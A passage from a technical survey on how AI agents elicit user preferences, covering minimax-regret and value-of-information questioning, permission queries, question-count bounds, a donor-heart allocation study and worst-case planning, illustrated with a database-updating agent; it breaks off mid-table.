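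One of their rules picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces the maximum regret most. For the updating agent, this is "Fast or Careful?", since either answer leaves a maximum regret of 0.1. But the rule did badly in a simulation of bidding for three goods, where the agent had 27 possible combinations of bids and eight unknown utilities. It stalled after at most five questions, with the maximum regret still averaging 0.8 on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. With so many unknowns, every question soon had at least one possible answer that would leave the maximum regret unchanged, so by this rule no question was worth asking.

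Wang and Boutilier avoid this by weighting the improvement after each answer by the probability of that answer. They prove that, as long as some regret remains, at least one question has a positive expected improvement. In the same simulation, this rule brought the maximum regret below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the agent's actual loss was already below 0.1 after five questions.

All of these rules look only one question ahead. Vayanos and colleagues plan a whole set of questions, assuming the person will give the least helpful answers. Their method allows for limited inconsistency in the answers. It can also fix all the questions in advance, which is useful for a paper survey or for comparing several people's answers. But the number of possible answer sequences doubles with every question, reaching 1,024 for ten. For interviews that adapt to each answer, they therefore plan a fixed set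 of questions, ask one, and plan again.

### Asking for permission

Permission queries concern what the agent may do at all, which weights cannot express. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that must cross an office to turn off a switch. They divide the office's features into three groups. The robot knows it may change the free features, such as its own position, and must not change the locked ones, such as a priceless vase. It does not know whether it may change the unknown features, which include a carpet it might dirty, some doors and some boxes. To be safe, it treats them all as locked until the user says otherwise.

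The robot then works out which unknown features are relevant. A feature is relevant if the best policy would change it under at least one possible set of permissions. The quickest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is off limits, the robot would prefer to go through a door, possibly after moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are not on any route the robot would choose, whatever the user allowed, so it never needs to ask about them.

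To find the relevant features, the robot starts by assuming that everything is allowed. It plans the best route, notes which features the route changes, and plans again with some of those features locked. It stops when no new features appear. In the office example, this skips 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

The user may still not want to answer a question about every relevant feature, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh let the robot ask once, about k features. If u(q, c) is the value of the best safe policy after query q, when c is the set of features the user would really allow the robot to change, then the maximum regret of the query is

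MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where q′ is any other query about k features. Regret here measures how much better a different question could have turned out, and the robot picks the query for which this is smallest.

The test used a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places and one route known to be safe. Over 1,500 trials, the method always matched an exhaustive search, which became much slower as k grew. A greedy method, which built its query from the features of promising policies, did nearly as well when k was small. When k was close to the number of unknown features, even random queries did well because they covered almost all of them. The new method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features.

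Another of their examples shows how the greedy method goes wrong. Suppose the robot can ask two questions, and the user might allow it to open a door only if it closes the door again. Under the greedy method, the robot asks whether it may open the door and whether it may leave the door open, on the assumption that both answers will be favourable. But closing the door takes only one extra step, so the minimax-regret query covers the door and the carpet instead.

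The method needs a safe policy to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this requirement. The robot starts with a prior probability that each feature is free, and asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

In one example, the robot has two routes. Both need permission for feature 1, which the user allows with probability 0.5. One route also needs feature 2 and the other feature 3, each allowed with probability 0.6. A robot that starts with the feature most likely to be allowed on the route most likely to be allowed asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 lowers the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

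A permission query could establish that the updating agent must never restart the database during working hours. But if the firm allows all three policies, the agent still needs information about w to choose among them.

### The value of information

A Bayesian agent can work out in advance how much it expects to gain from a question q:

VOI(q) = Σ P(r) · max over π of E[w | r]·v(π) − max over π of E[w]·v(π)

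Here r ranges over the possible answers, P(r) is the agent's probability of each, and E[w | r] is the average weight vector after a Bayesian update on r. The result is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the answer and run the policy it would have run without asking.

A one-step agent takes each question's value of information, subtracts a penalty for asking it, and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, the agent stops asking and acts.

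The result depends on how reliable the agent thinks the answers are. "Fast or Careful?" is worth 0.45 to an agent that expects a correct answer. If the firm answers wrongly one time in ten, the question's value drops to 0.16, because the agent will sometimes run the wrong policy and can be less sure even when the answer is right.

The agent also needs to measure the burden of each question in the same units as its value. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user. They contrast this with the common approach of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Such thresholds need tuning for each task and ignore the stakes. An agent that is 80% sure might reasonably act without asking in a word game, but not in a medical diagnosis.

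Evaluations of question-asking agents also imply a penalty for asking, even if nobody chose it deliberately. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores household robots by dividing their accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right therefore scores 0.5, less than the 0.6 scored by a robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time. That penalty may suit a robot that fetches cutlery, but it would be far too high for prenatal testing.

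### Planning several questions ahead

One-step value of information can be zero for every question even when a short series of questions would be very useful. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the agent doesn't know which two. For each neighbouring pair, the agent has a decision that leads to one or the other with equal probability. It also has a safe decision that always produces the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

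Suppose the agent asks whether the user values outcome 1 highly, and the answer is yes. Two pairs are still possible, and the best decision for either is worth 0.725 on average, slightly less than the safe decision. If the answer is no, the alternatives to the safe decision are worth even less. Since no single answer changes its choice, a one-step agent asks nothing and takes the safe decision. But if the answers are reliable, two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair and raise the value to about 0.95, which clearly outweighs the 0.02 that Boutilier deducts per question.

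Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as a planning problem, in which the agent can either ask a question or make a final decision at each step. The unknown state is the user's preferences, which do not change. If B is the agent's current belief about them and B_r is its belief after answer r, the value of being in that position is the larger of two quantities:

- Acting now: max over π of E[w]·v(π), using the average weights under B
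- Asking: max over q of −c(q) + γ Σ P(r) · V(B_r)

Here c(q) is the cost of the question, γ is a discount factor, and V(B_r) is the value of the next position, from which the agent can again ask or act. A question's value therefore includes the value of any useful follow-up.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process whose state the agent can't see directly. Solving it exactly is impractical because the possible preferences and thresholds are continuous. Boutilier approximated the values in advance. For a problem with four outcomes, this took over three hours on a computer of the time, but the agent could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude, and the agent often looped or asked nonsensical questions.

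In the planning tasks of Tang and colleagues, the value of a missing fact often depends on what else the agent knows. They define this value as the smallest worst-case loss the agent can guarantee without knowing whether the fact holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, an agent schedules door-to-door rides. The value of a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes rises from 0 when the agent knows only its own records to 0.141 once it has learned everything else. The value of the fact that one vehicle must return early falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent that ranks its questions only once, at the start, will therefore sometimes ask the wrong ones.

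### REVOIR

The calculations so far need a list of policies and a mathematical description of what the user might want. A request in ordinary language comes with neither. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, get a language model to supply both. Their method, REVOIR, repeats these steps:

1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants, and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as probabilities.
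2. It drafts one or more possible actions, estimates how well each would satisfy the user under every hypothesis, and averages the estimates.
3. It drafts several questions. For each question and hypothesis, it simulates the user's answer, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering each question.
5. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, it simulates those corrections too, and adds their expected benefit to the value of acting now.
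6. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting. Otherwise, it acts.

ADAPT simulates a household where an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. These REVOIR results relied on a few example users in its prompt, and its score fell to 50–52% without them.

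Each question in this test carried a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. With a penalty this small, REVOIR stopped early only because it calculated that further answers would make almost no difference.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, against a variant that chose questions for their information gain. The variant is a good comparison because it uses the same hypotheses and also penalizes messages. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answering without asking any questions scored 0.49 out of 1. REVOIR's best answers scored 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, while the variant asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54. So choosing questions by value of information helped here mainly by reducing the number of questions, more than by improving the answers.

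General reasoning ability did not substitute for this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered several interpretations in one answer instead of asking. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. Such answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. An agent can't use this approach to avoid choosing between Fast and Careful, because it can't run both on the same machines at the same time.

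### Acting first and accepting correction

When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often chose to answer at once rather than ask. With a generous allowance for long messages, the Llama model asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, the model asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers scored slightly higher. The other methods didn't account for corrections, so they needed more exchanges in total when corrections were possible. With the tightest allowance, though, REVOIR's total also rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

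The updating agent can make the same calculation. Suppose that the policies' values are totals for a year, and that every w is equally likely. The agent could run Fast for a week and switch to Careful if the firm objects. Compared with asking "Fast or Careful?" first, this loses an average of 0.45/52, or about 0.009. The firm has to object only if w is below 0.3, which has a probability of 30%. If a question and an objection each reduce the firm's total by 0.05, asking first loses 0.05 and acting first loses about 0.024 on average.

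This works only if the firm can recognise a bad week and the agent can undo the damage. A correction a week later won't help if a hasty update has already destroyed data.

Real people's corrections are also less informative than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person with the missing facts. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. People's corrections still cut the share of plans that were impossible to carry out from 33% to 8%, after at most two revisions.

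The users in REVOIR's tests were all simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the simulation with human judgments of whether an answer was acceptable, and the two agreed in 72 of 89 cases. They also made the simulated user dismiss one question in five, and REVOIR kept its advantage. Neither check measured how much the agent would learn from a real person's correction, so REVOIR may act first too often.

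### Regret or expected value

Both approaches lead the updating agent to the same first question, "Fast or Careful?", but they can differ on whether to ask it. Suppose again that 95% of similar firms have a w of 0.8 and the other 5% care only about reliability. An agent that averages would run Fast without asking, so the question would help only the 5%. They would gain 3 points each, an average gain of 0.15 points across all firms. If asking lowers the score by 0.2 points, this agent doesn't ask, and the 5% lose 3 points each. An agent that wants to guarantee a maximum regret below 1 has to ask, however rare such firms are.

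They can also differ on when to stop. After the firm answers "Fast", the maximum regret is still 0.1, but the expected loss is only about 0.002. An agent with a regret limit of 0.05 therefore asks another question, while a Bayesian agent stops unless asking is almost no burden.

Regret-driven questioning needs no prior, but a single wrong answer can remove the user's true weights from the feasible set, and later questions will then cover only the wrong part of the range. A Bayesian agent that allows for wrong answers may ask the same question again. But if its prior is much too narrow, as priors from language models tend to be, it may calculate that no question is worth asking and never ask the one that would show the prior is wrong.

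Wang and Boutilier's expected-improvement rule combines the two approaches. It uses a prior to decide which question to ask, but uses maximum regret to choose the policy and decide when to stop asking. If the prior is wrong, the agent may need more questions, but its guarantee still holds as long as the answers are correct.

They tested this on a simulated traveller choosing between 20 flights, with preferences drawn from a narrow distribution. The agent found the best flight within four questions in every trial when its prior roughly approximated that distribution. Regret still fell very quickly with a uniform prior, which fitted the travellers poorly. The updating agent could likewise use records from similar firms to choose its questions, without relying on those records for its guaranteed bound.

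## How many answers are enough, and what they guarantee

Once the firm says it prefers Fast to Careful, the agent can promise that Fast is never more than 0.1 behind the best policy. This promise is a certificate, because the agent computes it from answers it already has. A firm that has to set aside staff time for the interview also wants an advance bound, which is a limit, known before the interview starts, on how many questions the agent will ask.

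A bound computed in advance on the number of questions can be far too loose to plan with. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, studied trees of choices and chance events in which the user's value for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is unknown. They prove that in a tree with n nodes, n⌈log₂(2n/δ)⌉ questions are always enough to bring the maximum regret down to δ. Their largest simulated trees had about half a million nodes, so for δ = 0.1 the bound allows more than 12 million questions. The simulated users answered 23 on average, because the program stopped as soon as it could certify a low enough maximum regret. The program also modelled the user's values as a smooth curve with few parameters, so each answer gave information about many outcomes, and the bound does not account for this.

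### What an error in the weights costs

Most advance bounds say how many answers will determine the weights to within some error. The agent then needs to know how much value such an error can lose. Suppose it estimates the weights as ŵ and runs π̂, the best policy for that estimate, while π* is the best policy for the true weights w. The loss is w·v(π*) − w·v(π̂), which equals

(w − ŵ)·(v(π*) − v(π̂)) + ŵ·(v(π*) − v(π̂))

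The second term is never positive, because no policy beats π̂ under the estimated weights. The first multiplies the error in each weight by the difference between the two policies on that goal, and adds up the results. Therefore

loss ≤ (sum of |wᵢ − ŵᵢ|) × (largest |vᵢ(π*) − vᵢ(π̂)|)

If the agent estimates w as 0.4, it runs Fast. If the true w is 0.3, Balanced would have been best. The weights on speed and reliability are each off by 0.1, for a total error of 0.2. Fast and Balanced differ by 2 points on speed and 1 on reliability, so the bound is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The actual loss is 3.8 − 3.7 = 0.1. The error in the weights shifts the comparison by 0.3 in favour of Balanced, but Fast was 0.2 ahead under the estimate, and the bound doesn't subtract that lead.

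An agent that doesn't know w can't tell which rival is best, so it must allow for the largest difference between any two policies. Here, that is the 7-point difference in speed between Fast and Careful. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 this way, the agent must know w to within about 0.007, which takes seven questions if each one halves the range. Asking "Fast or Careful?" gives the same guarantee after one question.

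### Bounds on the number of questions

To learn the weights of d goals to within ε, any method needs at least some constant times d·log(1/ε) comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this by counting. A user can answer a comparison in three ways (the first option, the second, or too close to call), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records of answers. The number of weightings that can all lie more than 2ε from one another grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1). If there are more of these weightings than records, two of them lead to the same record, so the agent must give the same estimate for both. That estimate is wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

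*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that comes close to this limit. With d goals, the weights can vary in d − 1 independent directions. The method takes these one at a time, halving the remaining range with each question until the true weights must lie in a small box. For six goals and an error of 0.05, 25 questions are enough, five for each of the five directions.

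The agent must be free to invent the options it asks about. Ge and colleagues also show that if it only receives comparisons someone else has collected, even an unlimited number of them may not be enough. For example, if one option in every pair is better on every goal, a user who makes no mistakes gives the same answers whatever the weights are.

Market researchers often use a method that tries to halve the set of remaining weights with each question. It works well in practice, but it has no guaranteed limit on the number of questions needed. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) explains that successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves a set that is thin in one direction and still long in another. The paper's method finds the smallest ball that contains the remaining weights, cuts through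 its centre in d − 1 perpendicular directions, and starts again. Each round multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(d − 1)). With six goals, an error of 0.05 and no information at the start, this gives a limit of 165 questions. In the paper's experiments on weights, this method converged about as fast as the older one.

The table compares these results, leaving out constant factors. Sieving is part of the method in the heart-transplant study.

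| Result | Number of comparisons | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | d·log(1/ε) | Weighted sum |
| Ge and colleagues | d·log(√d/ε) | Weighted sum, correct answers, any pair allowed |
| Wei and colleagues | d²·log(1/ε) | Weighted sum, correct answers, any pair allowed |
| Sieving (average number) | d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)) | Weighted sum, correct answers, any pair allowed |
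| Lower limit without weights | Exponential in d | Only that improving a goal never hurts |

The last row gives the result that first justified using weighted sums. Its proof uses outcomes that are good on exactly half of the goals and worthless on the rest. A person may approve of any collection of these outcomes, so knowing that they approve of one doesn't tell us whether they approve of another. There are 20 such outcomes with six goals and 184,756 with twenty. Finding one that two people both approve of may take an amount of information proportional to that number.

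The number of answers needed is also bounded when users compare policies instead of invented outcomes. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, assume a known Markov decision process with several rewards, one for each goal. The number of comparisons their algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows only slightly faster than the number of goals. It grows at the same rate if the user compares two small sets of example runs instead of two policies.

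### When the available policies change

Accurate weights, unlike a regret bound, carry over to new options, and the weight-error bound shows why. Only its first factor depends on what the agent knows about the user. The second depends on the policies, so the agent can recompute it for new options without asking the user more questions.

When Lockdown became available, the maximum regret of Fast rose from 0.1 to 3.3. If the agent had instead learned w to within 0.01, the summed error would be at most 0.02. No two of the four policies differ by more than 10 points on either goal, so the policy that looks best under the estimate would lose at most 0.2. The regret certificate was compatible with any w from 0.3 to 1, which was harmless only because Fast was best, or nearly best, throughout that range.

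### Weights for allocating donor hearts

The outcomes a heart-allocation system can achieve depend on the supply of donors, the patients on the waiting list and medical practice, all of which change over time. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore needed weights that would still apply after such changes.

Earlier studies of organ allocation usually asked people which of two patients should come first, or which features of a patient matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, since it asks people to design the rule rather than say what it should achieve. They asked instead about results for the whole system:

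- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among waiting patients who receive no transplant
- the share of waiting patients who receive a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

In one comparison, the second option gained 10.4 years per heart instead of 9.7 and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

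The algorithm has two phases. In the first, which lasts at most 30 questions, it tracks all the weights that fit the answers so far and finds a central point among them. It then shows the person two outcomes that would be equally good if that point were their true weights, and differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. This usually narrows the weights quickly, but it can stall when the target is very precise.

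The second phase, sieving, searches for the user's favourite among millions of invented outcomes, each a vector of length 1. The favourite among all such vectors points in the same direction as the user's weights, so finding it also reveals the weights. In each round, the algorithm draws a small random sample and has the user sort it by comparing outcomes. It then discards every candidate that cannot be better than the top of the sample, given this order. Each round removes at least half of the candidates on average. The answers from the first phase rule out many candidates before sieving begins.

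In simulations with six goals, 250 random questions were not enough to reach the target precision. Sieving alone took over 100 questions for the more precise targets, and the first phase alone took up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone, fewer than a minimax-regret method, and about as many as Ge and colleagues' method.

The people who finished answered about 40 questions on average, close to the simulated figure, and the fewest anyone needed was 17. But another 22 people gave up, and an advance bound on the number of questions is of little use to people who stop before reaching it. A certificate suits them better because the agent can compute one from however many answers it has.

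### Testing the learned weights

Each participant then answered ten more random comparisons. The learned weights predicted 80.0% of the answers that weren't "too close to call". Many of the misses were near-ties. Agreement rose to 93.6% when Zilberstein and colleagues also accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in value.

If everyone had fixed weights and answered without error, agreement at that tolerance would have been 100%, because when the estimated weights are within 0.05 of the truth, the estimated difference in value between two of these outcomes is off by at most 0.1. So about one answer in sixteen violated the assumptions behind the guarantee, through a slip, a change of mind or a preference that no weighted sum describes.

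Language models might have picked up such preferences from participants' written explanations, but they predicted answers no better than the learned weights did. They scored at most 73.1% without the weights and at most 79.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues showed them the weights too. Using the models only for close calls gave at most 77.7%. The best of these scores is four answers out of 130 below that of the weights alone, which is good evidence that the models added nothing here but weak evidence that they were worse than the weights.

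### From weights to an allocation policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights. Years of life gained averaged 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28, while no other goal averaged more than 0.12. They then computed the best allocations for January to March 2019, knowing which donors and patients would appear, and trained a neural network to reproduce those allocations without that information. The table shows simulated results for April to December 2019. The "life-years only" policy gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years.

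| | Current US rules | Life-years only | Trained on the weights | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value as a share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

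The trained policy reaches 0.95 of the hindsight optimum, compared with 0.66 for current practice. The policy that pursues life-years alone, with no survey, reaches 0.92, so it achieves about nine tenths of that improvement. The survey adds the remaining 0.03, most visibly in better access for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients. The value in the last row uses the participants' average weights, and surgeons or patients might weigh the goals differently.

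### Inconsistent answers

One wrong answer is enough to make a halving method permanently discard the true weights. Ge and colleagues address this by repeating each question and following the majority answer. The number of repeats depends on how often the user is right about the hardest questions that still matter. Suppose there are six goals with scores from 0 to 1, the target error is 0.05, and the user follows the logistic model with β = 10. The options in those questions differ by only about 0.022 in value, and the user picks the better one 56% of the time. To be 90% sure of the final estimate, the proof requires about 7,000 repeats of each question. Fewer might be enough in practice, but nobody would answer the same question even a hundred times, and repeated answers aren't independent when people remember their last one.

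Errors can also help the agent learn the weights. Suppose the firm compares Balanced with a policy worth (3,1), which is worse on both goals. A firm that never errs always picks Balanced, so the agent learns nothing. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a firm that cares only about reliability picks Balanced 73% of the time, and one that cares only about speed picks it 99% of the time. The agent can therefore infer w from the error rate, as long as the model of errors is right. Ge and colleagues prove that, under such a model, collected comparisons can be enough to learn the weights even where error-free answers would not be.

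A more practical defence is to allow for some error in each answer. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a user may misjudge a comparison by up to δ, and rule out only the weights that contradict an answer by more than δ. If the firm prefers Fast to Careful and δ is 0.5 points, the agent can conclude only that w is at least 0.25. The maximum regret of Fast is then 0.5 instead of 0.1. This weaker certificate still holds if the user misjudges a close comparison, but not if a manager with w = 0 clicks the wrong button, because Careful is 3 points better for that firm.

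Slack also adds up when a method combines answers. If the user ranks A above B and B above C, and each judgment may be off by δ, then A may be 2δ worse than C. Sieving relies on long chains of such comparisons, so Zilberstein and colleagues limited the total error in any deduction to 4δ.

They tested the methods on simulated users whose judgments were off by a random amount of up to 0.1, on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1. Their method's error stayed below 0.35, about 30% less than that of Ge and colleagues' method. An error of 0.35 is still seven times the target of 0.05, and means the estimated weights can point about 20 degrees away from the true ones. Vayanos and colleagues' method also tolerates some inconsistency, provided the errors across all the answers stay within a set fixed beforehand.

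### Changing priorities

The guarantees also assume that every answer describes the same weights. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) points out that numerical ratings can shift with a person's mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather. Comparisons tend to be more stable, but people's comparisons also changed in the kidney experiments.

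Suppose the firm has a w of 0.25 in January and says it prefers Careful to Fast. The agent runs Careful, with a certified maximum regret of 0.1. In March a competitor releases a better product, and the firm's w rises to 0.5. Careful now loses 2 points, although the firm's answer and the agent's calculation were both correct. If the agent asks again, the new answer contradicts the old one.

An agent can allow for gradual change in the weights by widening their range as the answers get older. If the firm's w might have moved by 0.05 since January, the upper limit rises from 0.3 to 0.35, and the maximum regret of Careful rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Once that regret exceeds what the firm will accept, the agent should ask again.

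### Preferences that weights cannot express

Suppose the firm needs a reliability of at least 2 and otherwise cares only about speed. When the agent asks "Fast or Careful?", the firm truthfully picks Careful, because Fast scores only 1 on reliability. The agent infers that w is below 0.3 and runs Careful, again with a certificate of 0.1. The firm would have preferred Balanced, which meets the requirement and is 5 points faster than Careful.

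A second question, "Balanced or Careful?", happens to correct the mistake. The firm picks Balanced, so the agent infers that w lies between 2/7 and 0.3, where Balanced is the best of the three policies. But the firm has no true w, because its preferences don't follow a weighted sum. If a policy worth (9, 1.9) becomes available, the agent values it at about 3.96 and Balanced at 3.74, so it switches and breaks the firm's requirement. Accurate weights carry over to new policies only if the user's preferences follow a weighted sum.

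Wei and colleagues show how to learn a curve for the value of a single goal, instead of a fixed value per point. They divide the goal's range into segments and treat the rise in value over each segment as a weight, so their method for weights still applies. The questions compare lotteries whose outcomes all lie at the ends of segments, where the approximation can match the true curve exactly. If outcomes fell in between, a truthful answer could rule out the right approximation. The total error comes partly from treating the curve as straight within each segment and partly from the uncertainty that remains after the answers. Shorter segments reduce the first source of error but add more unknown weights to ask about.

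Some users can't rank the options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two records of behaviour are incomparable because each is better on a different goal. Standard methods discard such answers. An agent might mistake them for ties, which would be worse. If a manager can't choose between Fast and Careful because speed and reliability conflict, treating this as a tie would set w at exactly 0.3.

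Drago and colleagues try to learn the goals themselves from these answers, without knowing how each record scores on each goal. They prove that with two or more goals, every model that treats incomparability sensibly makes the fitting problem non-convex, so ordinary software may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term proportional to the share of incomparable answers, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. With three or more goals, infinitely many sets of goals can explain the same answers equally well, even with unlimited data. The policy that is best for equal weights can always be recovered. So can the best policies for nearly equal weights, but the range of weights for which this holds shrinks as the number of goals grows.

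The updating agent avoids this problem because it knows how each policy scores on speed and reliability. The problem remains for an agent that must use comparisons alone to work out what its user cares about.

### Missing goals

A list of goals can also be incomplete. Suppose the firm also wants to spare its staff night work, and Fast requires much more of it than Careful. If the firm prefers Careful for that reason, the agent will attribute the choice to reliability and estimate w too low.

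Questions about the listed goals cannot reduce the loss caused by a goal missing from the list, even if they reveal the listed weights exactly. If the missing goal adds m times its score to a policy's value, and the chosen policy scores D points lower on that goal than the best policy does, the agent's loss can exceed its certified bound by up to m·D. With m = 0.2 and D = 5, that is 1 point.

Asking about invented outcomes instead of real policies keeps some of this confusion out of the answers, because the user sees only scores on the listed goals. It also makes a missing goal harder to notice. The ten check questions in the heart study showed the same six goals as the rest of the survey, so the weights could have predicted every answer even if participants cared strongly about a seventh. Participants could have mentioned a seventh goal only in the optional written explanations, which Zilberstein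 and colleagues used to predict answers rather than to look for further goals.

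## What caution costs

An agent that has run out of questions may still be unsure of the weights. It can then choose a policy that protects the firm against the worst remaining possibilities, but this usually lowers the average result. The most protective rule is maximin, which picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest:

max over π of [min over w in W of w·v(π)]

| Policy | Lowest value | Average value if every w is equally likely | Average given up compared with Fast |
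|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 (at w = 0) | 5.5 | – |
| Balanced | 2 (at w = 0) | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 3 (at w = 1) | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Under maximin, the agent runs Careful, which raises the firm's lowest possible value from 1 to 3 but lowers its average value by 2 points. Balanced would raise the lowest possible value to 2 and lower the average by 0.5 points.

### Why maximin is so cautious

Maximin penalises a policy for cases in which every policy does badly. Fast's lowest value is 1, for a firm that cares only about reliability, but no policy is worth more than 4 to that firm. Maximin ranks Careful above Fast because Careful's lowest value is 3, even though Careful's maximum regret is 7 and Fast's is 3.

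Like minimax regret, maximin ignores probabilities. If only one firm in a million cared solely about reliability and all the others cared solely about speed, the agent would still run Careful. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) describes the main shortcoming of worst-case methods as this willingness to sacrifice performance in what may be the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one.

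Randomising lets the agent protect the firm while giving up less value. If the agent runs Balanced one time in seven and Careful the rest of the time, it averages about 3.71 on both goals, so the firm's expected value is about 3.71 whatever its weights. Both the lowest value and the average are higher than under Careful alone.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an influential use of worst-case planning. It describes a designer who writes a robot's reward with surroundings such as grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer forgot to mention. If it follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

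Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β·w·φ)

where φ is the robot's expected total for each feature when it follows the written reward in the original surroundings, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Those surroundings contained no lava, so the written reward reveals nothing about the true weight on lava. The robot draws a sample of possible weights from the posterior and picks the path whose worst value across the sample is highest. Since some of the sampled weights make lava very bad, it goes around.

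In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward. It did so even without a lava detector, using only raw sensor readings. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier had labelled every patch of ground as one of the familiar types.

The same planning keeps the robot away from anything good that it hasn't seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that it avoids "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold", and expected follow-up questions to the designer to fix this. Their main test recorded only how often the robot touched lava, so it shows the benefit of caution but not what the robot loses through detours and missed opportunities.

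They also found that the robot did better when it took the worst weights separately at every step, which is even more pessimistic than taking them once for the whole path. If the updating agent runs Fast for one period and Careful for the next, the step-by-step minimum is 1 + 3 = 4, although no single w makes the total less than 5. This probably helped because the sample of weights was small. One sampled set of weights might reveal the danger of lava and another the danger of grass, while few sets revealed both.

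Another weakness of worst-case planning is that its choice depends on where each scale starts. Averaging and minimax regret avoid this problem. Adding 5 to every policy's reliability score doesn't change how any firm would rank the three policies, but under maximin it makes the agent switch from Careful to Balanced. Adding 10 instead makes it switch to Fast.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each path against a reference. One reference was the robot's starting position, which they set to a value of zero under all the sampled weights so that the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another was the average features from the original surroundings. This worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps resembled the old ones.

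The choice of reference can decide the outcome. Suppose any w is possible and the updating agent uses the policy it is already running as its reference. Each of the three policies is worse than each of the others for some w, so the agent never switches. A firm keeps whichever policy it starts with, such as Careful or Fast.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a less extreme measure that averages the value over a chosen worst fraction q of cases. It needs a prior because both the fraction and the average depend on how likely each case is. As q approaches 0, CVaR approaches the lowest possible value, as in maximin, and at q = 1 it is the ordinary average.

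Fast does worst when w is lowest. If every w is equally likely, the average w over the worst fraction q of cases is q/2, so Fast's CVaR is 1 + 4.5q. Balanced also does worst when w is lowest, and its CVaR is 2 + 3q. Careful does worst when w is highest, which gives a CVaR of 3 + 0.5q.

| Fraction q | Fast | Balanced | Careful | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
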